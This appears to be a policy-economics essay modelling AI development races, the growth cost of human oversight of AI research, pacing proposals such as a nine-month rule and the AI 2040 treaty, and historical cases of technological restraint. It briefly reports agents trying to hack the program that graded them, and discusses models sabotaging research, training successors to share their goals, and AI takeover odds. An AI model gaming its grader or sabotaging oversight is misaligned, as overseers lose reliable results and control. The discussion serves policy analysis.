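Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is larger, or in other words if s is above Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford

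safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster when e is one and a 40% chance when e is one half.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between zero and one. On that scale, a team that abandons safety altogether can only just make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know everyone's capability |
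|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals and a larger prize both make the race more dangerous and, more surprisingly, so does knowing where each team stands. A runner-up who knows it is slightly behind can tell how little safety it has to give up to win, and the leader has to cut its own safety in response. Teams that don't know their position have less reason to cut safety, because they may already be ahead.

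This complicates proposals to measure AI companies' progress and publish the results. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, for example, is also useful to Anthropic's competitors. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, whereas Amodei wants evaluators inside companies so that an agreement can be verified. The measurements are likely to do the most harm if they are published well before an agreement is reached.

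### How large the leads are

Amodei's "few months" is a reasonable estimate of the gap between leading American companies. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In late 2025, it estimated that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by about three months.

These figures compare released models, and companies now withhold some of their best work. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. The true American lead may therefore be longer than the public one. The estimate of that lead is also months old, and one company's pace has recently doubled. A benchmark score is also weak evidence of who has the chips to run a model widely.

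Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. Amodei's target of an extra year or two is shorter but still exceeds the seven-month lead, so the United States could take that much time and stay ahead only if China slowed as well.

### When would a careful developer switch?

The race model does not measure time in months, so this example assumes that two developers race for about a year towards the same capability. One keeps humans in charge, and its rival has already automated its research. Luck can shift the result by up to twelve months in either direction, with every amount equally likely. If the developers are level, each has a 50% chance of winning, and each month of lead adds about four percentage points to the leader's chance. A developer gets nothing if it comes second or if either developer causes a disaster.

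The careful developer does better to keep humans in charge as long as

chance of winning with humans × (1 − risk with humans) ≥ chance of winning without × (1 − risk without)

Here the risk is the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster. Solving for the penalty at which the two sides are equal gives

largest tolerable penalty = (12 + lead) × (risk without − risk with) / (1 − risk with)

with the lead and the penalty in months. The table uses three pairs of risks. The 75% and 40% come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, whose authors use them as an example of what a strict safety regime might achieve while the United States stays ahead of China. The other two pairs are for readers who think the danger is smaller.

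| Risk if the winner's research is autonomous | Risk if it is human-directed | 3 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead | 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 40% | 5.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 11.1 |

The last four columns show how many months a developer would give up to keep humans in charge before switching to autonomous research. In the middle row, a developer level with its rival that loses 1.3 months wins about 44% of the time instead of 50%. A win is safe 90% of the time with humans in charge and 80% without them, so the developer's chance of winning safely is about 40% either way (44% × 90% or 50% × 80%).

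At today's penalty of about a month a year, a developer that puts the risks at 5% and 1% would already drop its checks. A developer that puts them at 20% and 10% would keep its checks unless it was well behind. Once agents finish 90% of tasks unaided, the penalty is about five months, and only a developer with the highest risk estimates would keep its checks. At 99%, the penalty is 30 months, and every developer in the table would drop them.

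A developer's lead affects the tolerable penalty much less than the level of risk does. Going from three months behind to seven months ahead roughly doubles the penalty, while going from the lowest risks to the highest multiplies it by more than ten. The tolerable penalty also rises with the value of coming second. If coming second were worth half as much as winning, a developer neither ahead nor behind would tolerate penalties of 0.9, 2.4 and 8.8 months in the three rows.

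If the rival also keeps humans in charge, a developer level with it would never switch at the highest risks, however many months it could gain. Certain victory with a 25% chance of avoiding disaster is worth less than an even chance of winning with a 60% chance of avoiding it. If both developers believed those figures, an agreement would need little enforcement. In the middle row, however, the rival's restraint raises the tolerable penalty only from 1.3 months to 1.5, so an agreement would need inspectors and fines. Sacks is right that a company may slow down alone, but it then accepts a disadvantage that a common rule would largely remove.

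Anthropic's behaviour fits the middle row. A 14-day waiting period sets a company back about half a month, which a company three months ahead would accept in every row. A 60-to-90-day period sets it back about two months, which it would accept on its own only if it thought the danger very high. Anthropic adopted the shorter period and asked Congress to impose the longer one on everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to investors' pressure to keep up in the race, which is much the same explanation in commercial terms.

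The result also depends on how far luck can move the finish. If that were six months instead of twelve, every limit in the "Level" column would halve.

### A small loss for the economy and a large one for a company

If human direction delayed everything by two months, an economy growing 2% a year would be about 0.3% smaller than it would otherwise be. In the United States, that is roughly $100 billion a year, or $300 a person, a difference few people would notice.

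In the two-developer example, losing two months to a rival lowers a company's chance of winning by eight percentage points. If winning were worth $1 trillion more than coming second, the expected loss would be about $80 billion, all borne by that company's shareholders. The $1 trillion figure is not extravagant, since Anthropic has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf.

A low growth cost doesn't by itself make a rule last, because the companies that lose lead time have a strong incentive to lobby against it or evade it. A rule that slowed every competitor equally would remove most of that incentive, but such a rule is much easier to arrange between companies in one country than between the United States and China.

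### Copying and theft

A follower can copy some of a leader's progress. It can *distil* the leader's model, which means training its own model on that model's answers, or steal the algorithms or the model itself. The AI Futures Project therefore expects slower progress in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing.

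Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying the United States, so that each month of American delay also delays China by half a month. A one-year American slowdown then shortens a seven-month lead by six months instead of twelve, leaving the United States one month ahead. With a two-year slowdown, the United States falls behind unless copying accounts for more than about 70% of China's progress. This partly supports Amodei's claim that the United States can pace development without losing its lead, but only for slowdowns at the short end of his range.

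Copying also reduces the reward for speeding up. If a rival copies half of every gain, a developer that dropped its checks to gain two months would end up only one month further ahead. It would therefore tolerate twice the penalty shown in the table above.

Theft can erase a lead, so security work is part of the race. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to protect the next model, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Suppose a theft would wipe out a three-month lead. If the delay sets progress back by the full six weeks, it has to lower the chance of theft by 46 percentage points to save as much of the lead, on average, as it uses up. If it sets progress back by only two or three days, as Lifland's model implies, a reduction of three points is enough.

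Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. A leader that kept its best models for its own research would leave rivals little to distil, and its advantage could grow with each generation. Stealing the models would then be the main way to catch up, and a rival state would have more reason to try. The AI Futures Project's stricter proposals would tend to have the opposite effect, because customers would get access to models before researchers could use them. One of these proposals would restrict AI research to models at least nine months old.

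### Could checked research be faster in the end?

Giving up safety doesn't always make a research team faster, though Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume it always does. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. A company that trusted grades from a hacked program would base its next experiments on false results, and might lose more time than it had saved.

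Estimates based on OpenAI's success rates put the research output lost to human checks at 17% at October's rate, 53% when agents finish 90% of tasks unaided, and 92% when they finish 99%. As a rough test, the checks avoid a net slowdown only if they prevent at least that share of the work from being wasted. In October, agents failed at 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the checks would meet this test if the average unnoticed failure wasted a third of a task's worth of work, which is very likely. At 90% success, each failure would have to waste about five tasks' worth, which is plausible when later experiments use the result. At 99%, each would have to waste about 90.

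Some mistakes do that much damage, such as a bug in code that every experiment shares. But a company could check for those and leave routine results unchecked, so when success rates are high, the argument supports careful sampling more than it supports approving every step.

A serious accident could also stop research altogether. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost as soon as it passed. Dropping checks now gains a company a month a year. If an accident led to a six-month halt for the company responsible, that gain would disappear once dropping checks raised the yearly chance of such an accident by 17 percentage points. For a gain of five months, the chance would have to rise by 83 points. If the gain were 30 months, a six-month halt could not cancel it, and a company that cared only about speed would drop its checks even if it expected the accident.

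## Proposed caps: older models for AI research, and the AI 2040 agreement

The AI Futures Project has proposed two ways to slow AI development without requiring people to approve each step of the research. One would keep AI companies from using their newest models in their own research, which would set them back about four months over two years, on a mid-range estimate. The other is an agreement between the United States and China to delay *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040. Under this agreement, the project still expects the world economy to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s.

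### The nine-month rule

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that a company wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. Customers would not have to wait, so a drug company could design molecules with the newest model while the developer's engineers were still writing training code with an older one.

The rule would weaken the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. It would also delay a model's first chance to sabotage that research or train its successor to share its goals. By then, customers would have used the model for nine months and might have noticed a problem with it.

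To enforce the rule, auditors would have to establish when a model's training ended and which work counts as AI research, and companies could dispute both. Companies keep adjusting models after release, and a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog thought it would be hard to say where training stops. An engineer who asks a model to speed up a data-processing program may be working on a customer's website or on the next training run, and the request looks the same either way. The reader also worried that models' abilities would build up without feedback from real use. After nine months, a company might have several stronger models waiting and no experience of how any of them behaves in research.

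### What the rule would cost in progress

If better models make a company's AI workforce four times as useful every year, nine months of growth makes it 4^0.75, or about 2.8, times as useful. The rule therefore leaves the workforce about 2.8 times less useful than it would otherwise be.

Research effort shrinks by less than labour does, because experiments also need computing power, which the rule doesn't limit. If labour and computing have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, effort falls by a factor of √2.8, or 1.7. If labour's weight is a third, the factor is 1.4.

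Diminishing returns then reduce the effect, because a company that has made fewer discoveries has more of the easy ones left. With equal weights, progress is 41% slower when the rule starts, 15% slower after a year and 4% slower after two. The table converts the lost progress into months, assuming that computing for experiments grows 3.7-fold a year, as it did at OpenAI, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

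| Weight of labour in research | Research effort without the rule, compared with the rule | Delay after one year | Delay after two years | Delay in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 times | 5.7 months | 8.1 months | 9 months |
| One half | 1.7 times | 3.2 months | 4.2 months | 4.6 months |
| One third | 1.4 times | 2.2 months | 2.9 months | 3.1 months |
| None | The same | None | None | None |

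The returns to research don't affect these figures, because the table measures only how late the research is. Duplicated effort does affect them, and if doubling research effort brings only 1.4 times as many discoveries, the figure for a one-year delay with equal weights falls from 3.2 months to 2.1.

The assumed fourfold growth may be too high for today's models. By the earlier estimate from OpenAI's success rates, the output of a researcher who checks agents' work rose by little more than a third between March and October 2026. At that rate, a nine-month lag shrinks the workforce by a factor of only 1.5 and sets progress back by about a month and a half after one year. Lifland's forecasts imply a longer delay because each late model also delays the next. Scaling up their two-month delay from a 60-to-90-day waiting period gives about seven months for the nine-month rule.

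That compounding becomes severe once AI does all the research. With an r of 1.9, the model of a company's feedback loop reached an infinite pace 14 months after full automation. With a nine-month lag it never does, because all the research in any nine-month period is done by models that existed before it began. At the current rate of software progress, a nine-month-old model also supplies only a quarter as much labour as a new one. Progress would therefore slow at first and take about 27 months to return to today's pace. A company could reduce the slowdown by keeping its human researchers. But a rule that delays progress by a few months now could later delay it by years, and companies would then have the most reason to fight it.

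If the United States alone adopted the rule, American researchers would work with models nine months old. Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, although Epoch AI has measured gaps from four to 14 months. So a Chinese developer using its own newest model would typically have slightly better AI help than an American one, though probably fewer chips to run it on. With equal weights, the rule would shrink a seven-month American lead by about four months over two years, or by about two months if half of China's progress comes from copying.

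### Reserving computing power instead

The AI Futures Project offers an alternative to the nine-month rule. Companies would have to spend, say, at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models.

A company could use the 25% for whatever it liked, but it would have to publish nearly all the code and results. Competitors could copy anything useful, so the company would have little reason to use that computing to get ahead, and auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The government would measure how fast AI was improving and adjust the percentages.

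Capping the share of computing spent on AI research would restrict that research much more than the nine-month rule. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies spend around half their computing on AI research. Kokotajlo recommended cutting this to about 10%. With computing growing 3.7-fold a year, a cut from 50% to 10% sets research computing back 15 months, and a cut to 5% sets it back 21 months. AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments, so the company would have less computing for both.

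Customers, however, would gain. If companies now use half of their computing to serve customers, requiring them to use at least 70% would give customers 40% more computing. Prices would fall, and output in the rest of the economy might rise for a year or two before the slower arrival of better models outweighed the gain.

The proposals also include a temporary pause, enforced by reserving all computing for customers, and a limit on risk. Under the limit, outside assessors might require each company to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month, which compounds to 11% a year. The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the ideal rule because it would let companies advance whenever they could show that doing so was safe. But it concedes that judgements of risk are subjective, which makes the rule more open to abuse or incompetence by a government.

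Readers also feared abuse. One argued that a president could impose the proposals only by declaring an emergency, and that officials given such power would want more of it. Another disputed that the government could require pacing today. No existing law mentions training runs or computing allocations, and the reader estimated that going from a first draft to an enforceable rule would take four to six years. A third replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both can be right, since a law passed quickly after an accident would still need auditors to enforce it. So far only METR has employee-level access, at Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw it. A cap on AI research would probably need auditors with a legal right of entry, like the one bank examiners have.

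### What AI 2040 restricts

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which an agreement succeeds. It recommends this agreement, which it calls Plan A. Five of its authors put the chance that Plan A will happen at between 3% and 15%, and all five consider an unrestricted race more likely.

In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and halt all new training for the rest of the year, while companies keep running the models they have. Training resumes in 2030 under a cap on AI capability, which both countries raise together. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, they stop raising the cap. They spend the next five years learning how to make AI trustworthy, and only then let companies move towards superintelligence.

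Companies must also make their research public. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this is radical because anyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment that researcher can run. If outsiders find a method alarming, the governments can agree to ban it. Regulators steer companies towards larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked.

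Inspectors check compliance by tracking chips. Chip factories and the owners of large data centres declare their purchases and sales, and by the end of the first year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing. Inspectors also fit data centres with devices that confirm nobody is training a new model. One approach is to limit how fast data moves between racks of chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calculates that a rack serving users needs to receive only about 20 kilobytes a second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave those services running but block the much heavier traffic that large-scale training requires.

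The last safeguard is the threat that a government would lose its own computing power if it broke the deal. Each country builds its new data centres where the other can easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia.

### Fast growth under a ceiling

The agreement slows the growth of AI's abilities but allows a huge increase in the amount of AI. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has computing equal to about 280 million of Nvidia's H100 chips around the start of the deal. By 2034 it has the equivalent of 60 billion, over 200 times as much. The share of work done by AI and robots, weighted by economic value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035. Output grows 50% in 2032. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

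| Economy | Restriction on AI | Growth per year | Output after ten years, start = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | Assistive AI only | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Agent World | None | 5.8% | 1.8 |
| AI 2040, Plan A | Ceiling on capability | 70% | 200 |

The restricted economy in AI 2040 grows far more than RAND's unrestricted Agent World, so the restriction can't explain the difference. AI 2040 assumes that robots soon build more robots, data centres and power stations, and that people buy as many as the permits allow. RAND's model doesn't include robots building more robots in this way.

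Most economists would side with RAND. Moll and Imas (2026) are optimistic about AI's future capabilities, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Even in the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is only 32% higher by 2030. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, thinks 50% growth over five years would already be extraordinary for a rich country.

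An economy can grow fast under a restriction and still lose a lot of output to it. AI 2040 describes its unrestricted path, Plan D, by the speed of software research, which reaches five times today's speed in early 2030 and 10,000 times a year later. It gives no matching path for output, so Plan A's acceleration penalty can't be calculated directly, but the growth rate shows how much output a delay would lose. In an economy growing 70% a year, being one year behind means having 41% less output. At 4.5% growth, it means having 4% less. If AI 2040 is right about the economy, Plan A may involve one of the largest losses of output any treaty has ever imposed, even as everybody becomes far richer than today.

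Voters might not mind the slower growth, because they are likely to compare their incomes with last year's, and in the scenario every American adult gets a dividend of $45,000 in 2032. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, also argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan's slow path is much faster than the fast path most AI enthusiasts have in mind. But military planners would notice the loss, because they would compare their forces with what unrestricted AI could give them.

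Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the danger. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and 25% under Plan D. If a takeover would mean losing everything, that improvement is worth giving up to 65% of the value of the future (1 − 25/72). Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, estimates a 55% chance under Plan D. Combining his figure with Lifland's 72% for Plan A lowers the acceptable loss to about 24%. People can therefore agree with the economic analysis and still reject Plan A if they think the danger is smaller.

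### Secret research and better algorithms

A reader commenting on the announcement argued that the AI Futures Project relies too much on controlling data centres. If researchers keep publishing ideas, the reader warned, somebody may find an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication, as the United States once did with radar. One author replied that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to them if there were political will and the drawbacks could be reduced.

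Publishing everything is meant to slow research by removing the commercial reward for a secret algorithm. But it might speed research up by attracting researchers, who like to publish, and letting every company build on the others' results. A podcast host reported in the same discussion that Romeo Dean, another author, largely agreed and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

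Regulators might not manage it. Another reader imagined an Indian company publishing a paper too vague for anybody to reproduce. An American agency of 200 people, busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre's effect on fish, takes months to react, and by then everybody has copied the method. The reader thought such supervision could at most halve the pace of research, and preferred to dismantle chip factories, which are easier to find than ideas. An author answered that this might work as well as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A, where legal projects have far more, and could be decisive in a world that had scrapped its chips.

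The amount of hidden computing therefore matters less than its size relative to the legal stock. Alexander expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would equal about 4 million H100s, and Eclibra's *90 страниц против одной реплики* (2026) estimates that a secret project would need only 1.5 million. By 2034, though, those 4 million would be less than 0.01% of the world's computing. The AI Futures Project calculates that a cheat would need more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage. The deal lasts about eleven years, so the margin is thin, and a single good algorithm discovered in secret could remove it.

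### The temptation to leave

An agreement that lets computing grow but holds back AI's abilities also makes it more rewarding to leave the agreement every year. Eclibra reports an economist's objection that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 100-fold by 2033, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, which would shorten the dangerous part of an unrestricted race from the roughly one year Lifland expects to about two weeks.

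AI 2040 relies on the threat to the data centres to prevent this, and it proposes switches that would let governments destroy the chips if the deal collapsed. That could work if both sides acted immediately. If a government hesitated for a month, the intelligence explosion could be over. But several years of safety research would already have been done, so a fast explosion in 2033 might still be less dangerous than a slow one in 2030.

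Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Differences in economic growth alone could shift the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, so after ten years the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one is about nine times what it was at the start. To address this, the plan would confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, with limits on the number of robots. But the countries would also have to negotiate those limits, and the one that is ahead would have to accept them.

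Alexander says the main risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the agreement with Iran barely survived two years. AI 2040 therefore favors Plan A over Plan S, an indefinite halt, although it acknowledges that a halt might turn out better. It expects even a well-run halt to break down within about a decade, having produced less safety research than Plan A would.

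### Both proposals allow agents

Neither proposal requires people to direct research. Under the nine-month rule, a company could hand all its research to autonomous AI researchers once the models were old enough. Plan A depends on agents for most of its growth. Both limit how capable the AI may be and let companies decide how much of the work it does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* is stricter because it would halt dangerous advances altogether, but it would also preserve access to current applications.

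A rule permitting only non-agentic AI would be much more expensive. By RAND's production function, removing AI and robots from the AI 2040 economy would reduce output by roughly 13% in 2032, when they do 20% of the work. In 2035, when they do 85% of the work, it would reduce output by roughly 71%, before counting the machinery left without workers. A country that wanted such a rule would have to adopt it early, and the cost of keeping it would then multiply within three years.

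Under Plan A's ceiling, governments decide when AI may improve, so extra speed in AI research has little value. If people who choose the projects and approve the main steps can still reach each new ceiling on time, keeping humans in charge of AI research alone adds almost nothing to the growth cost.

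## Growth that societies have given up for safety

On standard economic assumptions, people should turn down even 10% growth a year if it came with more than about a 5% chance of human extinction. They should accept much more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives. Societies have in fact given up billions of dollars a year to avoid far smaller dangers, sometimes for decades. Those restrictions probably lasted more because the people who bore the losses were scattered or compensated, and no military rival stood to gain, than because the losses were small.

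### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), Charles Jones weighs faster growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, so a year of life becomes worth more by comparison.

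The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is one, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is two, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and even infinite consumption can't raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling.

In the first version of the model, AI makes consumption grow 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should go on using it as long as

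value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10. If γ is 2, the left-hand side is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It starts at 6 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and involves a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 1, the left-hand side rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years. By then they would consume 55 times as much as today and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction.

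If the risk is 2% a year, the right-hand side is only five, and an average American shouldn't use the AI at all. But if γ is two, people who consume half as much should still use it for about five years. Rich and poor countries could therefore disagree about whether to use an AI system even if they agreed on how dangerous it was.

Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration. The second version avoids them by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With a γ of two and an effective discount rate of 1%,

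welfare = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the death rate and g is the growth rate. Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10% raises it to 341.7, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, welfare would be 458 and the acceptable risk would be 29%. Longer lives make such a difference because they offset the risk of death directly and don't lose their value as people get richer.

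| γ | 5.8% growth | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 21% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 5.8% column comes from applying Jones's formula to average growth in RAND's Agent World, because RAND's own break-even figures leave out disasters. On these assumptions, a country should keep AI assistive forever if doing so would avoid an extinction risk of more than 3.6%, unless autonomous AI would also save many lives.

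A temporary rule needs much less justification. Suppose γ is two and human-directed research brings no extra growth. Waiting a year for 10% growth would reduce welfare by 0.2%, or by 0.6% if the AI would also have halved the death rate. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the extinction risk that is acceptable in exchange for growth. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer as well. Jones concedes that the model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying like the certain death of 10% of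 people, and that many would consider the first much worse.

The risk people would accept for growth is also different from the amount of consumption they would give up to remove that risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner with a γ of one would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Jones's parameters give about 67%. In an economy growing 10% a year, losing two thirds of consumption returns people to the level of 11 years earlier. So even a planner willing to accept AI's risks for growth should give up a lot of consumption for safety if doing so doesn't change the growth rate.

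### Genetically modified crops in Europe

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes genetically modified crops as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the delays broke trade rules. The EU resumed approvals, but almost entirely for imports. European farmers can grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain. A 2015 law let member states ban the growing of approved crops, and more than half did.

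*The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (Park, McFarlane and colleagues, 2011) estimated that farmers lost between €443 million and €929 million a year. That was less than 0.01% of the EU's output, or between one and two euros per resident. The estimate covers existing crops, not varieties that European breeders might have developed if they could have sold them. Seed companies also lost a market, and the German firm BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012.

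Shoppers had little reason to notice the loss, and livestock farmers largely escaped it. Europe imports most of its soya for animal feed, and most of that soya is genetically modified. If the EU had banned these imports too, meat and dairy producers would have had a strong reason to oppose the policy.

The restrictions have lasted more than 25 years, and newer technology changed them more than trade pressure did. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the rules also covered gene-edited crops. Breeders and many scientists objected that some of these plants could have arisen through ordinary breeding. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited crops, but not the older kind of modified crop that contains genes from unrelated species.

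### Nuclear power

Abandoning nuclear power has been far more expensive. AI Impacts' list puts the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives. But *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the group's summary of its case studies, says some countries have lost tens of billions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, so Germany's phase-out, which economists have studied closely, is a better guide.

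*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost nuclear power. The published version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Even the original figure was only about 0.3% of German output.

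The people who died could not have known that the policy was responsible. Electricity users paid somewhat higher prices but could not easily separate the effect of the phase-out from the effects of fuel costs or wind power subsidies. The reactors' owners knew exactly what they had lost. They sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

A centre-left German government agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the decision months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors open only until the following April. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after Fukushima.

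High energy prices have since weakened opposition to nuclear power elsewhere. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and Italy's government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back. Both countries had borne the economic loss for years, but it became politically important only when voters saw it on their energy bills.

A long restriction can also make it harder to see what a society has given up. According to AI Impacts, each doubling of nuclear capacity lowered construction costs by a constant fraction until about 1970. Opposition and regulation then slowed building, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build cheaply. In the United States, safety oversight has raised construction costs tenfold. A government that compares today's expensive reactors with today's cheap solar panels will conclude that it loses little by doing without reactors, but they might have been much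 cheaper if countries had kept building them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Ordinary people gave up almost nothing for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and could do without biological ones.

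The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it under the cover of civilian biotechnology, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

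Soviet planners expected a military advantage that they would have lost by obeying the treaty, and with no inspectors they could pursue it at little risk. Suspicion of the United States also contributed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought they were catching up with a secret American programme, which in fact no longer existed.

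AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation more easily than it can prevent copying. Innovation requires capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules rarely attract innovation. This is encouraging for a rule on AI research, but Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, developed new weapons, including antibiotic-resistant strains, with a state budget and no hope of profit.

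### Do small losses make a rule last?

Two more of AI Impacts' cases let us compare restrictions that led to very different losses. In *challenge trials*, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Ethics boards discourage them, and nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until several vaccines had approval. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the necessary experiments.

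| Restriction | Rough loss | Main losers | Gain to a military rival | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops in the EU | €0.4–0.9 billion a year | Crop farmers, seed companies | Little | Since 1998, now loosening |
| Nuclear power in Germany | €3–8 billion a year | People breathing polluted air, electricity users | Little | From 2000, with a brief reversal |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion during the Covid pandemic | Patients and the wider economy | Little | Since 1974 |
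| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | People harmed by warming | Little | Since 1974, weaker since 2006 |
| Biological weapons | Close to zero | Weapons laboratories | Potentially large | The Soviet Union broke the rule from the start |

Of the five restrictions, the limits on geoengineering held best despite causing the largest loss, and the weapons ban held worst despite causing the smallest. AI Impacts looks for cases in which restraint held, so its list can't show how often large losses defeat restrictions. It shows only that a rule can survive an enormous loss, while the Soviet case shows that a tiny loss is not enough to protect one.

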